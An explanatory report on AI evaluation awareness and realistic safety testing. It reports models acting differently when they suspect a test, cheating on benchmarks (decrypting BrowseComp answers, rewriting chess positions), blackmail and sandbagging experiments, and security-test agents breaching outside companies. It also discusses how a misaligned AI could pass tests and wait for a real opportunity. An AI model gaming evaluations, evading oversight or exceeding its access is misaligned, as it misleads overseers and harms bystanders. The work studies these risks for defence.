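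A model may recognise a test and not mention it without trying to hide it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicts that later versions will recognise tests more often and mention them less. He expects some of this silence to be strategic, but thinks some will occur because the test is too obvious to mention.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one leading model because the model talked about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. An evaluator using the same rule might give a verdict on a later model that mentions tests less often, even if that model recognises more of them.

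In November 2026 Donnelly and colleagues published a way to check whether researchers can detect a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. The check requires knowing whether the model believes each prompt is a test, which is difficult. They therefore trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reveal this, using about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. The researchers then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the sign.

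The sign worked largely as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added it to 5 per cent of answers, but to 94 per cent when the prompt stated that this was a test. When the prompt stated that there was no test, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every benchmark the researchers tried this way. Without either statement, the model nearly always added the sign to its answers to multiple-choice exam questions and rarely added it when working as an agent. It seems to have been much better at recognising the format of an exam than the purpose of a safety test.

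Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using three families of existing methods. The best version of each had a median AUROC between about 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one benchmark none was clearly better than chance. They call this an easy case because their model relied on obvious cues. The result is a reason to be cautious about figures such as the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which also depend on reading a model's internal state, though Anthropic used different tools on a different model.

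### Whether recognition changes what a system does

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a precise definition of the effect that a tester would want to measure. Their Evaluation Differential is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer will accept up to 10 per cent in real use. If the differential is minus 20 points, the real rate is:

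5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model would pass its test and still exceed the limit by a wide margin. The figure of minus 20 is invented, and the value for an actual model is hard to estimate because real use rarely includes an exact copy of a test.

OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed about their situation and then watched what they did. The models had been trained to avoid covert actions, such as hiding something from the people in charge. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation and less common when they introduced reasoning about being tested. This is some of the best evidence for the objection, because the researchers intervened rather than only observing a correlation.

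The anti-scheming training also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement might have come from recognising tests. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, while awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. If those figures come from comparable tests, the extra awareness could account for at most about 2 of the nearly 13 points of improvement, even if every newly aware run would otherwise have included a covert action. But if the 4.5 per cent counts only awareness the model stated, as such rates usually do, unstated awareness could account for more.

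Researchers can also alter a model's internal representations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that had grown stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment training. When Anthropic suppressed a feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model said far less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This is what one would expect if the model had been behaving better because the situation seemed fake. Abdelnabi and Salem used a similar method on other models in 2025. Donnelly and colleagues report that it also changed safety-related behaviour in those models, but that the size and even the direction of the change varied between them.

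Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, changed the information in the prompt instead. They gave models harmful requests disguised as role-play, recorded how often the response was safe, and checked the written reasoning for signs that the model had recognised a test. They told some models in full about the evaluation, and gave others background about safety testing, a mild suggestion to consider whether they were being assessed, and a memory of their five most recent tests. Each table cell gives the share of safe responses, followed in brackets by the share in which the model recognised a test.

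| Model | No added information | Told about the evaluation | Given a memory of recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) |
| QwQ-32B | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) | 58% (60%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% (0%) | 12% (8%) | 8% (2%) |

The results for Mistral Large look dramatic, and simply having a memory doesn't explain them, because a memory of ordinary chats produced only 15 per cent safe responses. DeepSeek-R1 fits the objection less well, because with a memory of recent tests it recognised a test 92 per cent of the time and still complied with nearly every harmful request.

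In another version of the experiment, Fan and colleagues kept the memory of recent tests but added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place. Mistral then showed signs of recognising a test only 6 per cent of the time, yet 72 per cent of its responses were still safe. This makes even the Mistral result harder to interpret. Either the model recognised tests without mentioning them, or a memory full of harmful requests made it more cautious whether or not it recognised a test. Fan and colleagues don't assume that the behaviour is strategic. They think it can come from training data in which people adapt to exams and interviews.

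Two studies from 2026 suggest that knowledge of testing can raise safety scores without such heavy prompting. According to Bharadwaj's summary, Aranguri and Bloom found that newer open-weight models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. Their comparison included two versions of the OLMo model with the same base model and training data. The later version had only been trained for longer, so the difference is less likely to have come from new material about tests.

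Deckenbach and co-authors studied models that had learned during training how evaluations are designed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the result suggests that such models may behave more safely in tests even if they never mention being tested. If so, monitoring the models' reasoning would miss the effect. Researchers also publish a great deal about how evaluations work, which could add to the problem if models are trained on it.

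### The studies that find little effect

Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often makes little difference to behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models, inserting remarks about being tested in some cases and removing them in others. Donnelly and colleagues report that this had at most small effects on the answers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that awareness of testing, and a habit of reasoning about how outputs would be graded, "appeared to have only modest behavioral effects".

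Knecht and co-authors, like OpenAI and Apollo, changed what a model's reasoning said about testing. But the two experiments used different models, and OpenAI and Apollo measured covert actions, which a model might have some reason to hide from a tester, while Knecht and co-authors measured answers. A remark about testing may plausibly matter more when there is something to hide.

Editing the reasoning also has limits as evidence. Heidari and colleagues compared their internal measure with the models' output, prompt by prompt, and the correlation never rose above 0.19. If the internal signal is recognition, removing a sentence about a test may leave most of that recognition in place. The small effects found by Knecht and co-authors are therefore better evidence about verbalised awareness than about awareness in general. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level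 Intervention* (2026) makes the related point that researchers need to distinguish between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

Behaviour can also differ between tests and real use for reasons that don't require a model to recognise a test, such as the format or phrasing of a prompt. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that asking the same questions in multiple-choice rather than open-ended form changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points depending on whether the user phrased something as a question. A developer who found that an agent behaved worse in real use than in tests would have to rule out such causes before concluding that the agent was behaving strategically, and some of them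 would be fairly easy to fix.

### Cheating on the test itself

Recognising a test can also distort a measurement of ability. METR had a related problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR said the figures were not robust.

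Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the oddly specific questions led the model to suspect a benchmark, and it then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

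These cases qualify the earlier point that an agent can't fake a skill it lacks, because an agent can sometimes pass a test without using the skill being tested. A pass is therefore good evidence of the skill only if the tester has checked how the agent did the task. Flight testers don't have this problem, because an aircraft can't alter its airspeed record to pass a test.

Neither case shows a long-term aim. A model that pursues only a high score on the current task, or that training has rewarded for high scores, would cheat in the same way. The two cases show that systems can exploit a test, but they are little evidence that current systems behave well in tests in order to be trusted later.

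### The sceptics' case about scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of ape-language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught apes sign language and believed they were close to conversing with them. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and Koko, a gorilla, learned over 1,000 signs. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was a 16-sign request for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

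Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in work on AI. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA and lied to him that it was blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't.

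Summerfield and colleagues also object to leading set-ups. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed an employee who was having an affair, but the scenario had been written to rule out other ways of achieving the model's goal. In another, models "sandbagged" on dangerous questions after being instructed to give wrong answers, which might show only that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflicts with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, people would not treat that as evidence that it threatened humanity.

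They don't conclude that scheming is impossible, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They also accept some results, such as the claim that OpenAI's o3 often cheats at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games.

Some of the studies described above address the complaint about controls. Fan and colleagues compared a memory of tests with a memory of ordinary chats, and Knecht and co-authors inserted and removed remarks about testing. Anthropic changed the suspected cause directly in its work on Sonnet 4.5. Two *EvalDetectBench* researchers also work at the UK AI Security Institute, and much of their paper corrects the kind of measurement error that Summerfield and colleagues worry about.

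Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the complaint about exaggerated language by claiming only that signs of a test now affect models' behaviour, not that models are aware in any deep sense. This effect is a problem for safety claims whatever the mechanism, since Ofria's digital organisms made his test useless without having any beliefs.

The complaint about leading set-ups is stronger. Fan and colleagues prompted their models to consider whether they were being tested, and in some experiments the awareness disappeared when they removed this prompting. A rate measured in a contrived scenario shows that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor estimate of how often an agent repairing ordinary code would do the same.

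### Which part of the objection the evidence supports

The best-supported part of the objection is that current systems can tell many tests from real use when asked. Several groups have found this with different methods, and the finding holds after correcting for known biases. There is reasonable evidence that recent Claude models also consider unprompted whether they are being tested, often without saying so, although the measured rates depend heavily on the test and on tools that may be unreliable.

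Recognising a test changes how some systems behave, but the effect varies too much for a single correction to work on all test results. DeepSeek-R1 recognised nearly every test and hardly changed its behaviour, while Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its sense that a situation was fake. A developer would have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic has not published such a measurement for its latest model.

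An effect of this kind weakens a clean test result without making it worthless. In the example at the start, the next step had a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe step would produce a visible warning sign four times out of five. Suppose the agent recognises 43 per cent of tests and hides the warning sign in all of those. (The figure is borrowed from Mythos 5.2 for illustration, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the model does this.) The chance of seeing a warning falls from 80 to about 46 per cent, and a clean result then gives:

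(0.1 × 0.544) ÷ (0.1 × 0.544 + 0.9) ≈ 5.7%

That is higher than the roughly 2 per cent the same result would give for an aircraft, but lower than the team's initial 10 per cent. A second clean result would lower it to about 3 per cent if the agent's chance of recognising one test did not depend on whether it had recognised the other. If the agent always recognised the same kind of test, repeating that kind would not lower the figure further.

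The evidence is weakest for an agent that behaves well at every stage because it expects more authority later. None of these experiments offered a model increasing authority over several stages, or varied how much it could gain by waiting. They mostly measured reactions to cues within a single task, and a habit learned in training could explain those reactions. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such an agent would be hard to detect and because the systems to which developers most want to give more authority are newer than most of those in the experiments.

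## Whether tests can be made close enough to real use

Many safety tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work. For every conventional group of tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. People who hold the fourth view of the aviation model blame the tests for this. They would keep staged autonomy but build the tests from real work.

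Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also object that conventional tests cover too few of the ways people use a model, and that testers deliberately choose difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate in a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. A test made from real work avoids much of both problems. It also gives the developer a forecast to check after release, much as a flutter team compares each measurement with its prediction.

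### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, starts with a conversation between a user and a released model. OpenAI removes identifying details, picks one of the user's messages and deletes everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and another AI model with fixed instructions counts instances of the kinds already listed. The share of bad answers is the forecast for public use. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on the new model's real conversations.

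Williams and colleagues tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, including the four below. The figures are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
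| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

For the first behaviour, the replay forecast was nearly exact, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of three. For the last, the replay forecast a fall but the rate tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

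The method was better at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts, though the sample is small. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates, partly because many rates barely moved. The researchers had also improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the data they were forecasting.

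Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can probably fix these differences more easily than they can predict how users will change. The replay also seems to remove most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones.

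Rare failures are much harder to reach. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up at all in a million replays:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

Yet if agents failed once in 10 million decisions, the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August would have contained about 100 failures. Williams and colleagues suggest testers could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correct for the skew. Even that might miss a failure that depends on an ability or tool the old model didn't have.

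### Giving a replayed agent something to act on

A chatbot's answer is only text, but an agent's next step depends on the results of its last action. Testers need a substitute for live systems during a replay, because an unreleased agent acting on the real ones could cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

The simplest substitute for a real tool is one that returns invented results. The digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents this way, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the screening has caught faulty tool calls. But the simulated tools don't change anything, so the screening can't test for lasting changes and side effects, which are a large part of what a tester wants to know about a coding agent at step 3.

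OpenAI went further, using about 120,000 records of its own employees working with coding agents. It had another AI model simulate the agents' tools. That model had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the record of what originally happened, a library of past tool results and read-only access to network services. If the agent ran a program, for instance, the model could run it in the copy and return the actual result. A judge then saw pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time when the model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

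But the judge was GPT-5.4, and the agent under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might detect what the judge missed. OpenAI also used only work for which it had the complete code. Still, this is good evidence that a developer can build realistic tests of a coding agent's everyday work, including work inside the company.

### Tests built from the AI Security Institute's own work

Replay covers what people already ask for, which rarely gives an agent a good opportunity to sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make such opportunities look real. They started from records of staff at their own organisation, the UK AI Security Institute, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One AI model summarised each real task. A second gave the task to the agent and made up the user's messages and the tool results. The researchers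 also copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages long conversations to make the setting more convincing.

This gave the researchers real and simulated versions of the same kind of work. When they asked Claude models which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than chance. The best, an early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

The researchers then used the same set-up for research tasks that gave the agent a chance to commit sabotage. The agent worked as an assistant inside an AI company and might have to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, that model was the agent itself. The Claude models could tell these transcripts from real use, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

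Souly and colleagues separate cues in the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from cues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove the first kind but can do much less about the second, because the test is useful only if the task offers a serious opportunity. Their partial answer is that if agents one day do such tasks for real, the same features should make them suspect a test then too, so their conduct in the test would still be a fair guide. This argument holds unless the real task also contains something that proves it is real.

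The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, including GPT-5. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed some of them and found only false alarms. This is some evidence that the models don't often sabotage research. However, two of the Claude models often refused the tasks, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done had it accepted. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they could miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was very confident of getting away with it.

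### Marks of the model that came before

A replayed conversation is flawed as a test because it shows the new model answers under its own name that another model wrote. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice text they didn't write. They asked each model trivial questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the ones it answered consistently. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that took the opposite side. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own words for insertions. With more help from the prompt, it caught 95 per cent of those made to look like its reasoning.

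Some of the clues were unintended side effects of software. In one set of transcripts, a testing tool had put hidden formatting tags into another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking it hadn't written the messages.

When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration, but it could still affect what they did. In 28 per cent of cases where the conversation contained a false earlier answer, Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference without identifying the insertion. A developer can't assume that borrowed messages make no difference just because a model doesn't mention them.

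OpenAI's check on test recognition doesn't show whether messages written by another model help a model recognise a test, because it replayed GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations. OpenAI's forecasts are more reassuring. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's answers in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with its answers in conversations it had begun itself, and no rate differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Another model's messages therefore seem to distort the rates of ordinary misbehaviour only moderately, at least when the two models are closely related. An agent looking for signs of a test might make more use of those messages.

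### Opportunities that cost too much to fake

Even a perfect replay would leave out the situations that worry people most. In a 2026 post, Vojta Kovařík and a co-author argue that a capable, strategic and misaligned AI can ask how much work its situation would have taken to stage and whether anybody would have done that much, so it doesn't need to look for signs of a test. A message saying that the sender has seized a nuclear arsenal and asking whether to make the AI ruler of the world takes a minute to write, so the AI should assume a test. But if an AI has unrestricted internet access and has to spy on a foreign country's computers, it can look wherever it likes. A tester would have to fake everything it might look at and keep all the documents, passwords and dates consistent.

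Kovařík and his co-author conjecture that the most important tasks will often be the hardest to fake, because they need the largest amount of real information. They admit they have no formal proof. Their argument also assumes that the AI has its own aims and is patient enough to wait, but current evidence gives little support for this assumption.

*Deployment Awareness* defines its title term as an AI's ability to recognise that a situation is certainly real. However realistic the tests were, a misaligned AI with this ability could pass them all by waiting for such a situation before misbehaving. A misaligned AI without this ability could still take the gamble calculated earlier for indistinguishable tests.

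The idea also affects how to read OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.2 labelled almost the same share of real and replayed conversations as tests, but similar averages could hide a small group of real conversations that no replay resembles. If one in 1,000 real conversations were unmistakably real, the comparison would barely show it, but an AI waiting for such conversations would have plenty of opportunities.

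A commenter on the post doubted that staging a realistic test would be so expensive. An AI that thinks it is 2026 might be in a test run in 2032, when better tools have made a fake setting cheap to build. A tester could also invent the surroundings as the AI explored them, and rewind whenever the AI noticed a contradiction.

According to the reply in the comments, this is possible in principle but would not be easy for a complex situation. A smart AI would keep noticing inconsistencies, sometimes between events far apart in time, so the tester would have to rewind a long way. At other times the AI would become suspicious and the tester wouldn't know why. The tester might find it easiest to build a large part of the environment properly. Tests in the distant future would never take place if the AI had a policy of seizing such opportunities, because it would already have seized the real one.

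The AI Security Institute already uses a modest version of the reader's proposal. Its tester model generates tool results during the test and can rewind when the agent refuses a task or mentions a test. This worked well for ordinary coding tasks, which supports the reader. It worked less well for the sabotage tasks, but the models mostly pointed to the subject of those tasks rather than to contradictions in the details, so this doesn't prove the reply right. The study did not require simulating a whole company or letting the agent explore the open internet.

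An AI company can build a realistic test of research work more easily than an outsider can, because it already has the data that an outsider would have to invent. Kovařík and his co-author think the most promising response is for organisations to test AI on work they really do, and OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding sessions is close to that. The difficulty is keeping the test from affecting the real work without revealing to the AI that it is a test. In their example, a researcher submits a grant proposal and later tests whether an AI would have sabotaged it. By then the deadline has passed, and a confirmation email or a ticked box in a task list could reveal the test.

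A developer could also give the agent less information, but only if it did the same in real use. If it cut off the internet only during tests, the agent could infer from a working connection that the work was real. This restriction barely hinders an agent repairing a fault in a sandbox, but it hinders one running a research programme much more, because that agent needs to read other researchers' publications.

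### Looking inside the model

A developer could also use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to detect reasoning about whether a situation is real and treat it as a warning sign. Kovařík and his co-author think this is worth trying but doubt that it can make testing reliable enough. If a tool could reliably show what an AI was thinking about, developers could use it to check the AI's aims directly. A less reliable tool might detect an agent wondering whether it was in a test but miss one that learned the task was real from facts it gathered to do the task.

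The first of these points seems too strong, because an imperfect tool can still be useful when behavioural tests reveal nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in ten is waiting for a real opportunity and passes every behavioural test. An internal check flags six in ten of those agents and, wrongly, one in ten honest ones. If the check doesn't flag an agent, the chance that it is waiting falls from 10 per cent to:

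(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 4.7%

Repeating the check would add little if it missed the same agents every time. Nobody knows the real detection rate for agents that wait, and the methods Donnelly and colleagues tried on an easier problem did only moderately better than chance.

*Deployment Awareness* adds that training against reasoning that a tool can detect may favour models that behave the same way without detectable reasoning. A developer would therefore have reason to keep at least one tool out of training. It would also have to act on an ambiguous warning when it badly wanted to release the model.

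Developers would also need to measure the model's behavior alongside any internal signs that it recognizes a test. Anthropic's tool detected such signs in a test of destructive coding, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the published results didn't compare the model's behavior in that test with its behavior in matching real tasks.

### Claiming less from each test

Evaluators can also draw narrower conclusions from tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A claim that an agent can do something still holds, at least for the conditions in which the agent did it. A claim about how often the agent does something in real use becomes weaker. Claims that some misconduct stays below a limit are the most fragile, and their example is a model that schemed in 5 per cent of tests.

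Their proposed audit starts with the exact claim. The auditor prepares a test-like and a realistic version of each task, checks whether independent people can tell the versions apart, and runs the same model on both. The auditor then removes suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. In the final report, the auditor puts the original claim beside whatever narrower claim the evidence supports. If nobody can build a defensible realistic version, the auditor has to report that the original claim is undetermined.

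For example, a company might find that its coding agent never opened a forbidden password file in 1,000 sandbox tasks. Even if the agent behaved identically in real use, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 tasks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the company could not simply claim that the agent respects access limits. To make a fair claim, it would give that figure, name the model version and cover only tasks like those in the test.

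Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what counts as real use, since it could choose a comparison that favors itself. Outsiders don't have the developer's private records, but they can partly substitute WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed those conversations, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for old conversations, but it is unclear whether a public collection would work as well for agents.

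### Which steps of the ladder realistic tests could justify

For the coding agent, the value of a realistic test depends on how much of the agent's real situation a tester can reproduce.

| Step | Realistic test | What a clean result could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggesting edits | Replay past requests with the new model | Use by programmers who check every edit | Rare faults that a programmer might miss |
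| 2. Working in a sandbox | Repeat past tasks in a copy of the project, with the same limits as in real use | Work in the sandbox, with approval before anything leaves | Conduct with wider access |
| 3. Changing shared code | Replay the company's own coding sessions with simulated tools | Limited changes of the kinds tested, with continued checks | Rare faults, side effects and slow-developing harm |
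| 4. Running research unattended | No close equivalent for the whole job | Claims about particular abilities | Conduct when the agent is sure an opportunity is real |

Realistic tests could justify the first two steps. A sandbox is already a copy, so a tester can easily make another, and an agent with little outside access has few ways to confirm that its work is real. People also still approve whatever leaves the sandbox.

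At step 3 the case is only partial. A good replay of repairs to internal reporting tools would support letting the agent repair those tools, but not the company's login system. The replay could also miss a flaw like the one in the file permissions example, because it would end with the programming session, long before anyone lost access.

Step 4 has a more basic problem, which is that replay needs records of an earlier agent doing similar work, and a developer has none until it has let an agent do that work. Records from step 3 would cover shorter tasks done under closer supervision. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. An agent with open internet access and its developer's model weights would also have many ways to check whether its situation was real.

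The developer could still split step 4 into parts. Week-long research tasks on an isolated network, without access to important model weights, would be much easier to reproduce in a test than the full job. Realistic tests might eventually justify allowing those longer tasks while still denying the agent access to the internet and the weights.

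## Who has been harmed by test flights and by AI agent tests

The objection about outsiders assumes that test flights mostly harm their own crews, while AI agents often harm people uninvolved in the test. Both assumptions need checking, because test aircraft have killed many people on the ground and, until 2026, there was little public evidence about whom AI agents harm. Developers and evaluators have since described enough incidents for a first comparison.

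### Test-flight deaths aboard and on the ground

The best evidence would be a count of every death in flight testing, split between people aboard and people on the ground. That count is hard to find, so people usually argue from well-known accidents. The table lists five, with the usual published death tolls, though accounts of the Seattle crash differ by one or two deaths.

| Accident | Purpose of the flight | Deaths aboard | Deaths on the ground |
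|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 prototype, Seattle, 1943 | Development test of the engines | 11 | About 21 |
| DH.110, Farnborough air show, 1952 | Public display | 2 | 29 |
| DC-7B airliner and F-89 fighter, Pacoima, California, 1957 | Routine checks of both aircraft | 5 | 3 |
| Gulfstream G650, Roswell, New Mexico, 2011 | Take-off performance test | 4 | 0 |
| Airbus A400M, Seville, 2015 | First flight of a new aircraft before delivery | 4 | 0 |

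The Gulfstream crash is the closest of the five to envelope expansion. The crew were measuring how a new business jet took off with one engine at idle, to set the speeds that ordinary pilots would later use. The jet stalled just above the runway, at a smaller angle to the airflow than Gulfstream had predicted, and a wingtip hit the ground. Both pilots and both flight test engineers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that Gulfstream had not investigated the rolls properly. The NATO manual's rule for flutter is to halt whenever a result disagrees with the prediction, and a team that applied that rule here would have stopped before the crash at Roswell.

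The A400M that crashed was a newly built aircraft that Airbus was checking before handover. Air forces were already flying the type, so the flight was not meant to expand its envelope. Soon after take-off, three of the four engines stopped responding properly, apparently because an installation error had removed data that the engine software needed. Four of the six people aboard died.

The B-29 flight was also a development test, but it took off from an airfield in a city. An engine caught fire, and the bomber hit a meat-packing plant as the crew tried to return. The crash killed about 20 workers, a firefighter and everyone aboard. The same prototype had suffered an engine fire on its first flight, seven weeks earlier. The bomber was a wartime secret, so the workers could hardly have known about the risk, let alone accepted it.

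At Farnborough, the prototype DH.110 broke up in a turn during a public display, and wreckage fell into the crowd. Its crew were not collecting data. At Pacoima, an airliner on a check flight before delivery collided with a fighter whose crew were testing its radar. Wreckage fell on a school playground and killed three boys.

The five accidents in the table killed 26 people aboard and 53 on the ground. Excluding the air display, the totals are 24 aboard and 24 on the ground. Excluding the two routine checks as well leaves 15 aboard and 21 on the ground, and excluding Seattle too leaves four aboard and none on the ground. We can learn very little about flight testing as a whole from these totals, because three of the five accidents are in the table only because they killed bystanders.

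Adding other crashes can just as easily shift the balance towards deaths aboard. A YB-49 flying-wing bomber crashed in 1948, killing five people. An X-15 rocket plane crash killed its pilot in 1967, and the break-up of SpaceShipTwo killed one of its two pilots in 2014. Nobody on the ground died in these accidents. Together with the Gulfstream and Seattle crashes, they bring the total to 22 deaths aboard and 21 on the ground, with all 21 in a single accident. In a longer list, crews would probably make up a larger share of the deaths, since people tend to forget crashes that killed only those testing the aircraft.

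In 1943, an activity very similar to modern envelope expansion killed more people on the ground than in the air. After Pacoima, the US authorities restricted test flights to open water or approved, thinly populated areas, and the experimental certificate described earlier follows the same principle. So harm in modern envelope expansion probably does stay with the crew, but partly because regulators limit where the flights take place.

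### Whom AI agents affected in 2026

Some of the AI incidents have first-hand accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The details below about Meta, Google and the Australian portal come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

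| Who was affected | Whose test or agent | What the agent was doing | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Security evaluation | Access to dozens of servers and limited private data |
| A company that shared its name with a fictional target | Anthropic | Security evaluation | Access to several hundred rows of live data |
| The owners of 15 computer systems, including a security company | Anthropic | Security evaluation | Harmful code ran, and the security company lost credentials |
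| A third company | Anthropic | Security evaluation | Unauthorised access, until the agent stopped |
| One company | Meta | Security evaluation | Unauthorised access |
| Three companies | Google | Security evaluation | Unauthorised access |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Unclear | Access to the portal, but not to personal information |
| A volunteer or employee who maintains open-source software | AISI | Security evaluation | Pressure from invented people to approve harmful code, which the maintainer refused |
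| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Practice tasks on random web pages | A false tip about a murder, which went to spam |

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Its staff caught the intrusion themselves, without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, to look for answers.

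OpenAI's agents also harmed OpenAI itself, causing an outage in a service that its researchers used and later gaining full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The harm to OpenAI resembles that of a test-flight accident, because it fell on the organisation that chose to run the test.

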